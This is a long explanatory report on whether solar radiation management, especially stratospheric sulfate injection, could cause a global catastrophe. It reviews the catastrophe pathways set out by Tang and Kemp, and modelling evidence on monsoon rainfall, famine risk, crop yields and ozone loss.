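# Could solar radiation management itself be a global catastrophic risk?

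## What is solar radiation management, and what would count as a catastrophe?

Solar radiation management (SRM) is the deliberate reflection of a little sunlight back into space to cool the Earth. The term covers several proposals for limiting global warming, also called solar geoengineering or solar radiation modification. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a policy briefing from Britain's national academy of sciences, uses "modification" because "management" might imply more control over the climate than anyone has.

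Interest in SRM has grown as emission cuts have fallen short. The years 2015 to 2024 averaged about 1.24°C warmer than pre-industrial times, and the briefing cites a United Nations estimate that current policies would lead to peak warming of about 3.1°C this century. The Paris Agreement's goal is to keep warming well below 2°C.

Sunlight delivers an average of about 340 watts to each square metre of the planet, according to *Sunscreen for the planet*, a magazine essay in Works in Progress, and the Earth reflects roughly 30 per cent of it. The carbon dioxide that people have added since pre-industrial times traps a further 2.3 watts per square metre of outgoing heat. Climate scientists call such a change in the Earth's energy balance radiative forcing, which is positive if it warms the planet and negative if it cools it. Reflecting an extra 0.7 per cent or so of the incoming sunlight would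 cancel this 2.3-watt forcing, but the carbon dioxide would stay in the air and keep acidifying the oceans. SRM hides warming only while it runs. The warming it is holding back at a given time is called the masked warming, and much of the argument about catastrophe depends on how large it gets.

### How stratospheric aerosol injection works

The most studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). An aerosol is a suspension of fine particles or droplets in air. The stratosphere is the atmospheric layer above the weather, and it begins at about 8 kilometres at high latitudes and 20 kilometres in the tropics. In most proposals, aircraft would release sulfur dioxide gas there. Over about a month, the gas reacts with hydroxyl radicals, which are highly reactive fragments of water molecules, and turns into sulfuric acid. The acid vapour condenses into tiny droplets, called sulfate aerosol,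 which scatter some incoming sunlight back to space. Researchers have also studied calcium carbonate, titanium dioxide and other solids as substitutes for sulfur, but they know less about how these would behave.

Winds spread the droplets around a hemisphere within a few months, but few cross into the other hemisphere unless they are released near the equator. Recent modelling studies therefore simulate releasing droplets at both 30 degrees north and 30 degrees south, which cools the globe more evenly than releasing them only at the equator.

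The droplets then sink out of the stratosphere over one to two years. Similar particles in the lower atmosphere last only days or weeks, which is the main reason for flying so high. But about a fifth of any carbon dioxide released today will still be in the air in a thousand years, so lasting cooling from SAI requires renewing the layer for as long as the excess greenhouse gas remains. The Royal Society warns that this could mean many decades or even centuries, with the end date unknown at the start.

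The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines gives a sense of scale. It put an estimated 10 to 18 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere. The resulting sulfate layer cooled the Earth's surface by 0.3 to 0.5°C at its peak in mid-1992, according to the Royal Society. Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026), written for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, gives 0.2 to 0.6°C. The cooling faded within a few years.

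Climate models suggest that keeping the planet 1°C cooler would take 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, roughly the amount Pinatubo released in its eruption. A steady supply of that size would cool the planet more than the single eruption did because the oceans respond slowly. Most of the eruption's aerosol was gone before the oceans could adjust, whereas a sustained layer would keep cooling them. About half of the full temperature response to a lasting forcing arrives within ten years. Industry already emits more than 80 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, according to Works in Progress, but most of it stays low in the atmosphere, where it cools far less per tonne.

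The tonnage figures are uncertain, partly because injections become less efficient as they grow. More of the acid condenses on existing droplets, which get bigger, reflect less light for their weight and fall faster. Simulations suggest that this loss of efficiency may become significant above 10 to 20 million tonnes a year. Models also disagree about the forcing a given dose would produce. Five models run with the same 20 million tonnes a year gave values from −0.8 to −2 watts per square metre. Volcanic eruptions let modellers check the chemistry and the early cooling against observations. But a single pulse cools the land much faster than the sea, and modellers can learn little from it about how decades of continuous injection would affect recurring patterns such as El Niño.

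A second technique, marine cloud brightening, would spray fine sea-salt particles into low clouds over the ocean so that the clouds hold more and smaller droplets and reflect more light. Most of the debate about catastrophe concerns SAI because it would be easier to scale up to cool the whole planet and scientists understand its effect on climate better.

How much SAI anyone would use is a separate matter from how it works. The Royal Society sketches three cases:

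- In "peak-shaving", governments cut emissions hard and remove carbon dioxide from the air, and SAI trims the top off a temporary overshoot. The masked warming stays modest and eventually falls to zero.
- In a strong deployment, emissions cuts remain limited and SAI holds the temperature at a fixed target, so the dose and the masked warming climb year after year.
- In a medium deployment, SAI takes the edge off rising temperatures without aiming at a target.

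Two people who accept the same science can disagree completely about the danger if one pictures the first case and the other pictures the second.

Nobody has deployed SAI at a scale that affects climate. Make Sunsets, an American start-up that sells "cooling credits" and releases sulfur dioxide from balloons, has come closest. In 2025 it told the US Environmental Protection Agency that its balloons had released about 0.1 tons in total, Poulin reports. Cooling the Earth by 1°C would take at least 80 million times that amount every year. Stardust Solutions, a US-Israeli company, announced in October 2025 that it had raised $60 million for outdoor experiments, but it is unclear whether it has conducted any. Harvard researchers abandoned their own small balloon experiment in 2024, after Indigenous and environmental groups had opposed a test flight over Sweden.

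Kushnir (2026) observed in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, in December 2026, that governments have not decided whether they want the technology. Scientists have not settled whether they could recommend it either. In *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, Gruener (2026), writing for Reflective, an organisation that promotes research on SAI, complains that after six decades of papers nobody can say whether the world could use SAI responsibly or should rule it out. Every claim about its dangers therefore rests on models, evidence from volcanoes, or reasoning from how states and complex systems have behaved in other settings.

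### Where the bar for catastrophe lies

Almost any large change to the climate would hurt somebody, so "catastrophe" needs a threshold. Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, made the first attempt at a full account of how SAI might contribute to global catastrophe. They define a global catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly kill 10 to 25 per cent of the world's population and disrupt one or more critical global systems, such as food supply. With a little over eight billion people alive, that means roughly 800 million to two billion deaths. By comparison, the Second World War killed about 3 per cent of the people then living.

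Serious regional harm can fall far short of this. If SAI weakened a monsoon, ruined several harvests in a row and killed ten million people, that would be among the worst disasters of modern times and ample reason to oppose deployment. Yet the death toll would be only about one eightieth of the minimum in Tang and Kemp's range.

Human extinction is far beyond the top of the range, since a disaster that killed a quarter of humanity would still leave about six billion survivors. Tang and Kemp treat extinction risk as a separate category. A catastrophe could lead to extinction mainly if a second disaster struck before societies had recovered from the first.

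Tang and Kemp attach no probability to the word "plausibly" in the definition. They count an outcome as plausible if it is consistent with what people know of physical and social systems, which is a stricter test than possibility and a much looser one than likelihood. SAI could therefore qualify as a global catastrophic risk and still be very unlikely to kill people on that scale. Showing that it qualifies also would not settle whether it is worse than the warming it would offset, a comparison Tang and Kemp expressly leave open.

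### Four routes to catastrophe

Tang and Kemp sort the ways in which SAI could add to global catastrophic risk into four.

The most obvious route to catastrophe is direct harm, where the physical and ecological effects of SAI would by themselves kill enough people to reach the threshold. The authors reviewed the studies on rainfall, vegetation, ozone and sulfate fallout and concluded that none of the known effects looks remotely capable of this, particularly under limited use. They did not rule it out, because few researchers had studied worst cases and because an unforeseen tipping point in the climate system is hard to exclude.

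SAI could also contribute to a catastrophe by triggering another disaster or making one worse. Tang and Kemp find the first link tenuous, because the only large-scale disaster they think SAI could plausibly spark is a major conflict, possibly a nuclear one. They are more concerned that SAI could worsen a disaster, such as a nuclear war in a world that relies on it. Soot from burning cities would add to the cooling from the sulfate layer. The war would also wreck the aircraft, airfields and governments that maintained the layer, so survivors would face rapid heating once the soot and sulfate cleared. When Tang and Kemp wrote, researchers had modelled nuclear winter and the end of SAI separately but not together.

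Systemic risk concerns small stresses that spread. Supply chains, food markets and health services depend on one another so closely that a local failure can cause disruption elsewhere. When one ship blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, the losses were roughly $6 to 10 billion. SAI would alter harvests, the range of some diseases and relations between states. Each change might be modest, and some might be welcome, since certain studies project higher yields of maize, wheat and rice under SRM. The concern is that several would happen at once in systems with little spare capacity. This risk is the hardest of the four to assess. Tang and Kemp found only four papers on the health effects of SAI, and the crop studies they reviewed made assumptions too different to support a clear conclusion.

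The last route is latent risk, a danger that stays dormant until another shock triggers it. One example is a thick sulfate layer that masks the warming from a high concentration of greenhouse gas. While the flights continue, the world is cooler and most climate risks are smaller. If a large enough shock stops the flights for long enough, the masked warming returns within years, which is called termination shock. SAI would therefore make likely outcomes milder but unlikely ones much worse, and Tang and Kemp regard this as its largest contribution to catastrophic risk.

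The paper accepts that these four routes overlap. A nuclear war that interrupts SAI, for example, is both an interaction between catastrophes and a case of latent risk being realised. The paper is a structured literature review with a diagram of causes and effects. It rates the evidence as limited for almost every pathway it examines, and it does not estimate how likely SAI is to bring about any of them. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (Tang and Kemp, 2024), a book chapter that lightly revises the paper, keeps the framework and concedes that the paper explored only the best-evidenced and most likely channels. The framework is useful because it separates claims that opponents of SRM often treat as one. Evidence that SAI would dry out a region bears on direct harm and perhaps on systemic risk, but it has almost no bearing on latent risk, which would exist even if SAI had no side effects.

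### Why the answer depends on dose and politics

Tang and Kemp conclude that whether SAI is a global catastrophic risk depends on how much warming it masks, which they call its thickness, and on the state of international politics, so there is little use in asking the question in the abstract. They think a small deployment that states coordinate well would carry negligible risk and might well do good, while a thick one in a divided world would carry many dangers, above all the latent risk.

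They argue that governments are most likely to use SAI in the conditions that make it dangerous. Its advocates often present it as an emergency measure, and an emergency here means severe warming after cooperation on emissions has failed. If this argument is right, the benign version, in which governments use a little SAI and coordinate its use, is the least likely to happen. But this is a judgement about politics that no model or historical record establishes. A group of governments might adopt peak-shaving early and calmly, as part of a plan to reach net-zero emissions, and much of the research that the Royal Society reviews assumes coordinated use of this general kind.

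Public debate about the dangers of SRM tends to centre on side effects, unilateral deployment and moral hazard. Side effects, especially on rainfall, bear on two of the four routes, direct harm and systemic risk. Unilateral deployment, in which one state goes ahead without the agreement of the others, makes a badly designed or excessive programme more likely. Because cooling is cheap, that state may set a level that suits only itself, which economists call the free-driver problem. Moral hazard is the tendency of SRM, or the mere prospect of it, to weaken efforts to cut emissions. It would not kill anyone by itself, but the extra carbon dioxide emitted as a result would add to the warming that SAI must then mask.

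Testing only those three would miss the risks that most worried Tang and Kemp. One is latent risk, which depends on the programme being interrupted. Even if a programme had mild side effects and unanimous consent, and had not slowed emission cuts, stopping it suddenly while it was masking a great deal of warming could do enormous damage.

Conflict also belongs on the list, since it is the one plausible way SAI could start another catastrophe. A dispute over the sulfate layer might lead to fighting. In *Planetary Power*, a study for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Lazard (2026) sees signs that this concern is becoming less theoretical, as states and companies increasingly appear to pursue these technologies for a strategic edge while the rules to govern them lag behind. Fighting over something else might also ground the aircraft that maintain the layer.

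## Could the change in rainfall cause mass famine?

If the side effects of SRM killed people on a vast scale, they would most likely do so through failed harvests. Tang and Kemp judged that no known effect of SAI comes close to causing deaths on that scale. But SRM changes rainfall, and the Asian monsoon alone is a vital source of water for nearly half the world's people (He, Peng and Yu, 2025).

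### Why SRM cannot restore temperature and rainfall together

The atmosphere loses more heat as infrared radiation than it absorbs from sunlight and from the ground's own radiation. The heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud and rain makes up most of the difference. Global rainfall can therefore increase only if the atmosphere loses heat faster, and it must fall if the atmosphere loses heat more slowly.

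McGraw and Polvani (2025), in *Direct Radiative Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosols on the Tropical Troposphere*, write the balance for any lasting change as:

ΔR + LΔP + ΔS ≈ 0

ΔR is the change in the heat that the air gains from radiation, and ΔP is the change in rainfall. L is the heat that each unit of rain releases, and ΔS is the change in the heat that the air picks up by contact with the surface. One millimetre of rain a day supplies the air with about 29 watts of heat per square metre. Global rainfall averages about 2.9 millimetres a day in climate models, so it supplies about 84 watts per square metre.

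Carbon dioxide affects rainfall in two opposite ways. It traps infrared radiation in the lower atmosphere, so the air loses heat more slowly and rainfall drops within days or months, before the surface warms. Over the following years the surface warms, the warmer air radiates more heat, and rainfall rises by 2.0 to 3.5 per cent for each degree of warming. Without SRM, the effect of warming is larger, so total rainfall increases. SRM removes the warming but leaves the carbon dioxide in the air, where it continues to reduce rainfall.

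Plants add to the suppression of rainfall. Leaves take in carbon dioxide through pores that also release water vapour, and the pores open less when the gas is plentiful. Less water evaporates from the land, so less falls as rain. *The hydrological impact of geoengineering in the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project (GeoMIP)* (Tilmes, Fasullo and colleagues, 2013) compared 12 climate models, and the one that left out this plant response had the smallest initial drop in rain.

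Quadrupling carbon dioxide warmed the models by an average of about 5°C and raised global rainfall by 6.9 per cent. When the modellers also dimmed the sun enough to cancel the warming, rainfall fell to 4.5 per cent below its pre-industrial level. Removing 5°C of warming therefore reduced rainfall by 11.4 percentage points, or about 2.3 per cent per degree, which is within the range that the models showed as they warmed. With carbon dioxide still quadrupled, the change in rainfall is roughly 2.3 per cent for each degree of warming that remains, minus 4.5 per cent.

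| Warming that remains | Effect of the warming | Effect of the carbon dioxide | Change in global rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C (no SRM) | +11.5% | −4.5% | +7.0% |
| 2.5°C (half offset) | +5.8% | −4.5% | +1.3% |
| 2°C | +4.6% | −4.5% | about zero |
| 0°C (fully offset) | 0 | −4.5% | −4.5% |

Global rainfall returns to its old level when SRM has cancelled about three-fifths of the warming, and further cooling reduces rainfall below that level. An operator can therefore restore the temperature or the total rainfall, but not both.

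### Cancelling all the warming

GeoMIP is a project in which modelling groups run the same SRM experiments and compare the results. Tilmes and colleagues used its most extreme design, which instantly raises carbon dioxide to 1,139 parts per million, more than two and a half times today's level, and cuts incoming sunlight by 3.5 to 5 per cent for at least 50 years. No government proposes anything like this, but the modellers wanted an effect large enough to stand out from natural variation in the weather.

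In these runs, summer rain over land fell by 7 per cent in the North American monsoon region, by 6 per cent in East Asia and South America, and by 5 per cent in southern Africa. The median change for Australia was zero. India lost 2 per cent, too little to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year variation. Evaporation from land fell by around 10 per cent worldwide, so soils received less water but also lost less. Months of heavy rain became up to 20 per cent less common than in pre-industrial times, whereas quadrupled carbon dioxide without SRM made them over 50 per cent more common.

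Farmers suffer mainly in the bad years, and a drop of a few per cent in average rainfall can make those years much more common. In the models' pre-industrial runs, yearly rain over India's monsoon region typically strays from its average by about 10 per cent. If the yearly totals follow a bell curve, rain falls at least 10 per cent below that average in about 16 years of every century. Lowering the average by 2 per cent raises that to about 21 years. A 6 per cent drop, as in East Asia, would raise it to about 34 if it happened in India. Fully offsetting a very large warming could therefore double the number of drought years in a place where average rainfall fell by only 6 per cent.

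These runs probably understate the drying that real aerosols would cause, because they simulated only a dimmer sun. *Solar irradiance reduction via climate engineering* (Niemeier, Schmidt and colleagues, 2013) compared several methods that gave the same cooling and found that rainfall responded differently to each, with aerosol methods weakening the water cycle most.

### Cancelling half of it

In *Halving warming with idealized solar geoengineering moderates key climate hazards*, Peter Irvine and five colleagues (2019) doubled carbon dioxide in a climate model with a grid of about 25 kilometres, then cut sunlight by 1 per cent to simulate SRM that offsets roughly half of the resulting warming. Global rainfall rose by 3.0 per cent without the dimming and by 0.5 per cent with it. The rule of thumb from the quadrupling runs, scaled down by half, would have predicted 3.5 and 0.6 per cent.

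The team then looked for places that the dimming had made worse off, meaning that their climate ended up further from the present one than under doubled carbon dioxide alone. They measured water supply as rainfall minus evaporation, which is a better guide than rainfall alone to the water left for farms and rivers. On this measure, the half dose made 0.4 per cent of the ice-free land worse off and 26 per cent better off, with no significant change in the rest. They repeated the exercise with the 12 GeoMIP models by taking the midpoint between each model's results with and without dimming. The share of land made worse off ranged from 0.3 to 4.8 per cent, with a median of 1.9 per cent. The few large regions that moved further from the present climate became wetter.

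This is good evidence against the claim that SRM must cause drought somewhere, but it applies to an even dimming of the sun at a moderate dose. The team found that once SRM has offset about half the warming, further cooling brings smaller benefits and leaves more land worse off. A country that insisted on cancelling all the warming would be choosing a dose at the drier end of the range.

### What newer simulations with aerosols show

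Later experiments simulated adding sulfur to the stratosphere instead of dimming the sun. Lee, Visioni and colleagues (2026), in *G6-1.5K-SAI and G6sulfur*, ran four models through a moderate-emissions scenario. From 2035 they injected sulfur dioxide at 30 degrees north and south to hold the temperature at about 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. From 2065 to 2084 this took about 12.5 million tonnes a year and offset 1.4°C of warming.

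Over that period the warming alone would have added 0.09 millimetres a day to global rainfall, and the injections removed 0.11. The net loss of 0.02 is less than 1 per cent of the total. In an earlier GeoMIP experiment, injection near the equator removed 0.14 millimetres a day for the same cooling, while the warming it offset had added only 0.05. The net loss was about 3 per cent, and parts of South America, central Africa and Malaysia became drier. Lee and colleagues caution that some of the difference arises because the older runs used a scenario with much higher emissions. In the new runs, most places outside the tropics had no significant change in rainfall. Near the equator, the models differed on which areas would become wetter and which drier.

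A sulfate layer can reduce rainfall even without cooling the surface. It absorbs infrared radiation from below, warms up, and radiates some of that heat back down. Less heat from condensation is then needed to balance the lower atmosphere's heat loss, so less rain falls. McGraw and Polvani isolated this effect in December 2025 by adding a thick sulfate layer while holding sea temperatures fixed. Average tropical rainfall fell by 2.1 per cent in both a NASA global model and a much finer model that simulates individual storm clouds over an idealised strip of tropical ocean.

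The agreement is partly luck, as the two models reached the figure by different routes. In a third set-up, which simulated a small patch of ocean at a resolution of one kilometre, rainfall increased because the aerosol thinned the heat-trapping high clouds so much that the air lost heat overall. That set-up exaggerated the heating from clouds even without the aerosol, so the decreases in the other two models are more believable. Losses were larger than average in the wettest parts of the tropics. But the paper concludes that nobody can yet predict the effect on rainfall reliably. It also warns that starting a programme too quickly would cool the land before the sea, which could disturb rainfall for a time.

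Their layer was more than twice as thick as the one Lee and colleagues needed, measured by how much light it blocks. If the effect scales with thickness, a programme like Lee and colleagues' would reduce tropical rain by about 1 per cent in this way.

### Drier than what?

Studies of the monsoon often seem to contradict each other because they compare SRM with different climates. In the quadrupling experiment, extra carbon dioxide raised India's summer rain by about 10 per cent, and full dimming brought it to 2 per cent below the pre-industrial level. SRM therefore cut the monsoon rain by about a tenth compared with the hot climate, but left it close to where it was before the warming.

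Several recent papers compare SRM with a hot world. Adeliyi and Akinsanola (2026), in *Sensitivity of projected Afro-Asian monsoon precipitation to solar radiation management*, found that SRM lowered both average and extreme monsoon rain across Africa and Asia relative to a scenario of very high emissions. It also exposed fewer people to downpours and changed the timing and length of the rains, which matters to farmers who plant by them. Asutosh, Tilmes and colleagues (2025), in *South Asian Summer Monsoon under stratospheric aerosol intervention*, studied the causes of a drop in average and extreme monsoon rain under SAI.

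A study by He and colleagues used six models to compare injection at the equator with emission cuts that gave the same cooling. It found that SAI dried the Asian monsoon region no more than the cuts did. In both cases, most of the decline in rainfall came from cooler air holding less moisture. On this evidence, cooling the planet by any means would remove some of the extra rain that warming brings.

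For famine, the comparison with today's climate matters more, because fields, dams and planting dates suit that climate. Compared with today, the rainfall changes under balanced injection are mostly small, but confidence in them is limited. SRM360, a website on sunlight reflection, notes that some studies project a drier India under SAI and others a wetter one. Reflective's *Expand GeoMIP* counts only seven Earth system models in the project, out of more than a hundred in the main international comparison of climate models, so a bias shared by several of them could be mistaken for agreement. Reflective's page on *Tropical Circulation* rates the uncertainty about the Indian monsoon as medium at 0.5°C of cooling, with low confidence in that rating. It cites simulations in which the tropical rain belt shifted even though the injections were balanced between the hemispheres.

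### Injecting into one hemisphere

The worst design cools only one hemisphere. Much of the tropics' rain falls in the intertropical convergence zone, a belt near the equator where the trade winds of the two hemispheres meet. The belt moves away from the cooler hemisphere. Its northward shift in summer brings the African monsoon to the Sahel, the dry strip south of the Sahara, so cooling only the Northern Hemisphere reduces the Sahel's rainfall.

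Haywood, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Asymmetric forcing from stratospheric aerosols impacts Sahelian rainfall*, used a British climate model to simulate injecting 5 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year into one hemisphere from 2020 to 2070. About 85 per cent of the aerosol stayed in that hemisphere. The planet cooled by 0.7 to 0.8°C, so the programme would have seemed successful if judged only by global temperature.

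Sahel rainfall was below normal in 11 of the 50 simulated years without SRM and in 44 with northern injection. Northern injection also cut plant growth by 60 to 100 per cent across Niger, Mali, Burkina Faso, Senegal, Chad and Sudan. With southern injection, only one year in 50 was dry and plant growth in the Sahel more than doubled, but north-eastern Brazil lost much of its rain. The modelled Sahel responds more weakly to ocean temperatures than the real one does, so the true effects might be larger.

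The Sahel drought that lasted from the 1970s to the 1990s killed up to 250,000 people and made 10 million people refugees, according to figures that the paper cites. A programme that nearly ended plant growth there for decades would probably be far deadlier. But the six countries together have roughly 160 million people, about a fifth of the 800 million deaths at which Tang and Kemp's range starts, so drought in the Sahel could not reach that threshold even if it killed everyone there.

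A global catastrophe would require the Asian monsoon to fail as well. There is some reason to worry about this, because cooling the north should weaken summer rains across the whole hemisphere. SAI researchers know about the problem, and the remedy is to inject on both sides of the equator. An operator might still inject only in the north, through incompetence or to hurt a rival. A volcanic eruption in the north could also unbalance a well-designed programme, although Haywood and colleagues suggest that injecting in the south could in theory offset a drought caused by a northern volcano.

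### Famines after eruptions

Volcanic eruptions provide the only real cases of a sudden sulfate layer over farmland. Haywood and colleagues examined Sahel rainfall from 1900 to 2010, after removing slow trends. Three of the four driest summers came soon after eruptions that put sulfate mainly into the northern stratosphere. The 1913 drought followed Katmai in Alaska, and those of 1983 and 1984 followed El Chichón in Mexico. Pinatubo, which spread its aerosol over both hemispheres, had no significant effect on the Sahel, and neither did Agung in 1963, which mainly affected the Southern Hemisphere. Haywood's model also produced Sahel drought when the sulfate was mainly in the north. But three droughts are a small sample, and a strong El Niño coincided with El Chichón.

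The record of older eruptions is more frightening but harder to interpret. The Laki fissure in Iceland erupted for eight months in 1783 and 1784. The Nile then ran very low for two years, and the French traveller Volney reported that Egypt had lost a sixth of its people to death or flight by 1785. Oman, Robock and colleagues simulated the eruption in *High-latitude eruptions cast shadow over the African monsoon and the flow of the Nile* (2006) and found that it weakened the African and Indian monsoons. Other natural climate variation may also have contributed to the Nile's low flow.

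The eruption of Tambora in Indonesia in 1815 brought snow and frost to New England and western Europe in the summer of 1816. The historian John Post described the hunger that followed as the last great subsistence crisis in the Western world. The world's population was then about one billion, so a catastrophe by Tang and Kemp's definition would have required at least 100 million deaths, and no estimate of Tambora's death toll is close to that.

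Tambora is a useful comparison because its sulfate layer was about as thick as the one McGraw and Polvani simulated, which is at the high end for SAI. But it could overstate the risk of famine, because the eruption chilled an unwarmed world within months and killed crops by frost, while SAI would offset existing warming. Societies in 1816 also had no railways or modern world grain market to carry food to the hungry. Tambora could also understate the risk, because an SAI programme would keep the layer in place for decades.

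### What would happen to harvests

Besides changing rainfall, SAI reduces heat stress on crops and dims and scatters sunlight, while the extra carbon dioxide that helps plants grow stays in the air. An estimate of crop yields has to combine all these effects.

*Estimating global agricultural effects of geoengineering using volcanic eruptions* (Proctor, Hsiang and colleagues, 2018) used real harvests to estimate how SAI would affect crops. It compared national yields of maize, soy, rice and wheat with the amount of volcanic aerosol overhead, including the years after El Chichón and Pinatubo, and separated the effect of the altered sunlight from the effects of temperature and rain. The change in light after Pinatubo cut maize yields by about 9 per cent and those of the other three crops by about 5 per cent. When the study applied this relationship to a future SAI programme, it found that by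 the middle of the century the damage from lost light would roughly cancel the benefit of cooler weather, leaving yields little changed.

Fan, Tjiputra and colleagues (2021) disagreed in *Solar geoengineering can alleviate climate change pressures on crop yields*. They simulated six crops with a detailed crop model inside a climate model, and found that global yields late in the century were about 10 per cent higher with SRM than with unchecked warming. The loss of light had almost no effect on yields in their model. Changes in rainfall had little effect because humidity mattered much more to rain-fed crops. Emission cuts that gave the same cooling lowered yields by about 5 per cent, mainly because there was less carbon dioxide to help the crops grow.

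The two studies differ mainly on how much crops suffer from dimmer but more scattered light. The volcanic data are real observations, but they cover only two large eruptions in 30 years, and other events in those years could have affected harvests. The crop model can isolate each cause, but its accuracy depends on how well its equations describe plants. *Optimal climate intervention scenarios for crop production vary by nation* (Clark, Xia and colleagues, 2023) finds that hot countries tend to do best with more cooling, while cold ones do best with little or none. None of the three studies projects a collapse of world food production.

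### How large a failure would it take?

Research on nuclear winter gives a rough idea of how large crop losses would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) modelled harvests after wars that put different amounts of soot into the stratosphere, assuming that countries stopped trading food. In the smallest war, crops yielded about 7 per cent fewer calories, and about 250 million people would have gone without food by the second year. A war that cut production by up to half could starve more than two billion. Reaching 800 million deaths would therefore take a loss between these two, probably of tens of per cent, with no food trade between countries.

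The projections for balanced SAI are far below that threshold. Even if Proctor's losses of 5 to 9 per cent came with none of the benefits of cooling, and all food trade stopped, the result would resemble that of the smallest war, at perhaps a third of the threshold. Cooler weather should offset most or all of the loss, so world food supply would probably change little and could rise. A regional drought could still kill millions even if the world's total food supply barely changed.

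The number of deaths from a harvest failure depends on food stocks and trade. World cereal stocks equal roughly 30 per cent of a year's use, and more than a third of cereals are fed to animals but could feed people in an emergency. The world could therefore have enough food to get through one very bad year. But China holds about half of the stocks, and hungry countries may be unable to pay for the rest. In 2007 and 2008, India, Vietnam and other exporters restricted rice exports, and the price roughly tripled within months even though the world harvest was good. A dispute over who had caused a drought with SRM would make such restrictions more likely.

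Several harvest failures at once would be worse, because importers would compete for a smaller surplus. The clearest precedent is the drought of 1875 to 1878, which struck India, China, Brazil and parts of Africa. A powerful El Niño was a major cause. Singh, Seager and colleagues (2018), in *Climate and the Global Famine of 1876–78*, put the deaths at more than 50 million, between 3 and 4 per cent of humanity. Colonial governments made the famine much worse by exporting grain and limiting relief. Even with those policies, perhaps the worst simultaneous harvest failure on record killed well under 10 per cent of humanity.

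Rainfall changes alone would probably go beyond that only if a programme cooled one hemisphere heavily, weakened the monsoons of Asia and Africa for several years running, and continued while food exporters halted exports. The operator could end such a drought by stopping the injections, since the aerosol falls out within a year or two, and in Haywood's simulation the Sahel's rains recovered after the injections ended. But people would first have to recognise the cause. In a country where rainfall already varies by 10 per cent from year to year, a smaller shift might take decades to prove, and the operator could attribute it to natural variation.

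## Could there be side effects that nobody has foreseen?

Researchers know to look for drought, but a side effect missing from every model would be harder to guard against because people would discover it only after deployment. The chance of such a surprise depends partly on how well scientists understand the side effects they already expect, most of which begin in the stratosphere.

### What sulfate does to the stratosphere

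Stratospheric ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorine and bromine destroy ozone. They come mostly from refrigerants and propellants that governments have restricted. Most of the chlorine is in compounds that don't destroy ozone, but reactions on the surface of sulfate droplets release it, especially in the cold air over the poles. The droplets also remove nitrogen oxides that would otherwise bind the chlorine again.

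Ozone overhead is measured in Dobson units (DU), and about 300 is typical. Bednarz, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Stratospheric ozone projections under sulfur-based stratospheric aerosol injection*, analysed three models from the experiment in which Lee and colleagues held warming at about 1.5°C. Global ozone was 1 to 2 per cent lower than in the same future without SAI. Over Antarctica in spring, the average loss between 2045 and 2064 was 15 to 33 DU. According to Reflective, chlorine pollution destroyed more than 100 DU there between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s. The ozone layer is now recovering under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that restricted ozone-destroying gases, so SAI would mainly delay the recovery. The global loss per degree of cooling roughly halves later in the century as the chlorine declines.

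Injecting at 30 degrees north and south disrupts tropical rainfall less than injecting at the equator, but it is worse for ozone. Injection at the equator tends to increase global ozone, because it changes the winds that carry ozone around the stratosphere.

Sulfate also absorbs infrared radiation and heats the air around it. Vattioni, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting solid particles into the stratosphere could mitigate global warming*, simulated injecting 5 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year. The tropical stratosphere warmed by up to 2.5°C, and water vapour, a greenhouse gas, increased by 18 per cent in the lower stratosphere. A warmer tropical stratosphere strengthens the polar vortices, the rings of wind around each pole, and speeds up part of the slow circulation that carries air from the tropics towards the poles. These changes can affect regional weather at the ground.

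The strength of the heating is uncertain. *Middle atmosphere chemical and dynamical effects in the CCMI-2022 stratospheric aerosol injection scenario* (Jörimann, Sukhodolov and colleagues, 2026) compared five models given the same sulfate layer and found that the heating differed by up to 4°C between them. The models agreed better on ozone, with a global loss of at most about 10 Dobson units in the first three decades.

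The sulfate eventually comes down, mostly in rain, and makes the rain more acidic. Cooling the planet by 1°C would add roughly 10 to 20 per cent to the sulfur dioxide that industry already emits, and more of it would fall far from industrial regions. The studies that Tang and Kemp reviewed in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* found the effect on ecosystems fairly minor, but Tang and Kemp warn that it could become serious if a programme grew much larger than those studies assumed.

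### Where the models are weak

The ozone hole is a precedent for an unforeseen effect in the stratosphere. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorine from industrial gases would destroy ozone, and models projected a slow loss of a few per cent. In 1985 British scientists reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. The models had left out reactions on the surfaces of polar cloud particles, and SAI would encourage similar reactions.

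A smaller oversight, discovered recently, was a bug that stopped these surface reactions from taking place on the injected sulfate in earlier SAI runs of the UK's main climate model. Bednarz and colleagues ran the model with and without the reactions, and the polar ozone losses appeared only with them.

The biggest gap in current knowledge concerns particle size. Sulfate droplets reflect sunlight best at about 200 to 300 nanometres, according to *On Nucleation Pathways and Particle Size Distribution Evolutions*, a study of aircraft plumes. Their size depends on how they form, collide and merge in the narrow trail behind the aircraft. Global models are too coarse to represent this. The one Vattioni and colleagues used, for example, spreads each injection evenly through boxes about 325 kilometres wide and 1.5 kilometres deep.

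Reflective reports that estimates of how fast new droplets form differ by a factor of 10,000, but that this changes the number of useful-sized particles by only a factor of two. Modest errors in the rate at which droplets merge have just as large an effect. Laboratories cannot reproduce a plume that evolves over weeks, and volcanic clouds are too different from such a plume to substitute for it. Even models tuned to the Pinatubo eruption do not reliably reproduce it.

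Researchers also disagree about where the particles would go. *Dependence of strategic solar climate intervention on background scenario and model physics* (Fasullo and Richter, 2023) compared two models from the same research centre and found large differences in how the aerosol spread across latitudes. In the ozone experiment, one model produced about twice as much droplet surface area as the other two, although it injected the least sulfur.

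Most of these errors would make SAI less efficient but not catastrophic. If droplets grew too large, the operator would need more sulfur for the same cooling, which would cause more stratospheric heating and acid rain. Errors in chemistry are more worrying, because the stratosphere is changing in ways that the simulations omit. Satellites burning up in the atmosphere may leave metal in up to half of all stratospheric sulfuric acid particles, and nobody knows how that would affect reactions on the particles' surfaces.

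### Would solid particles be safer?

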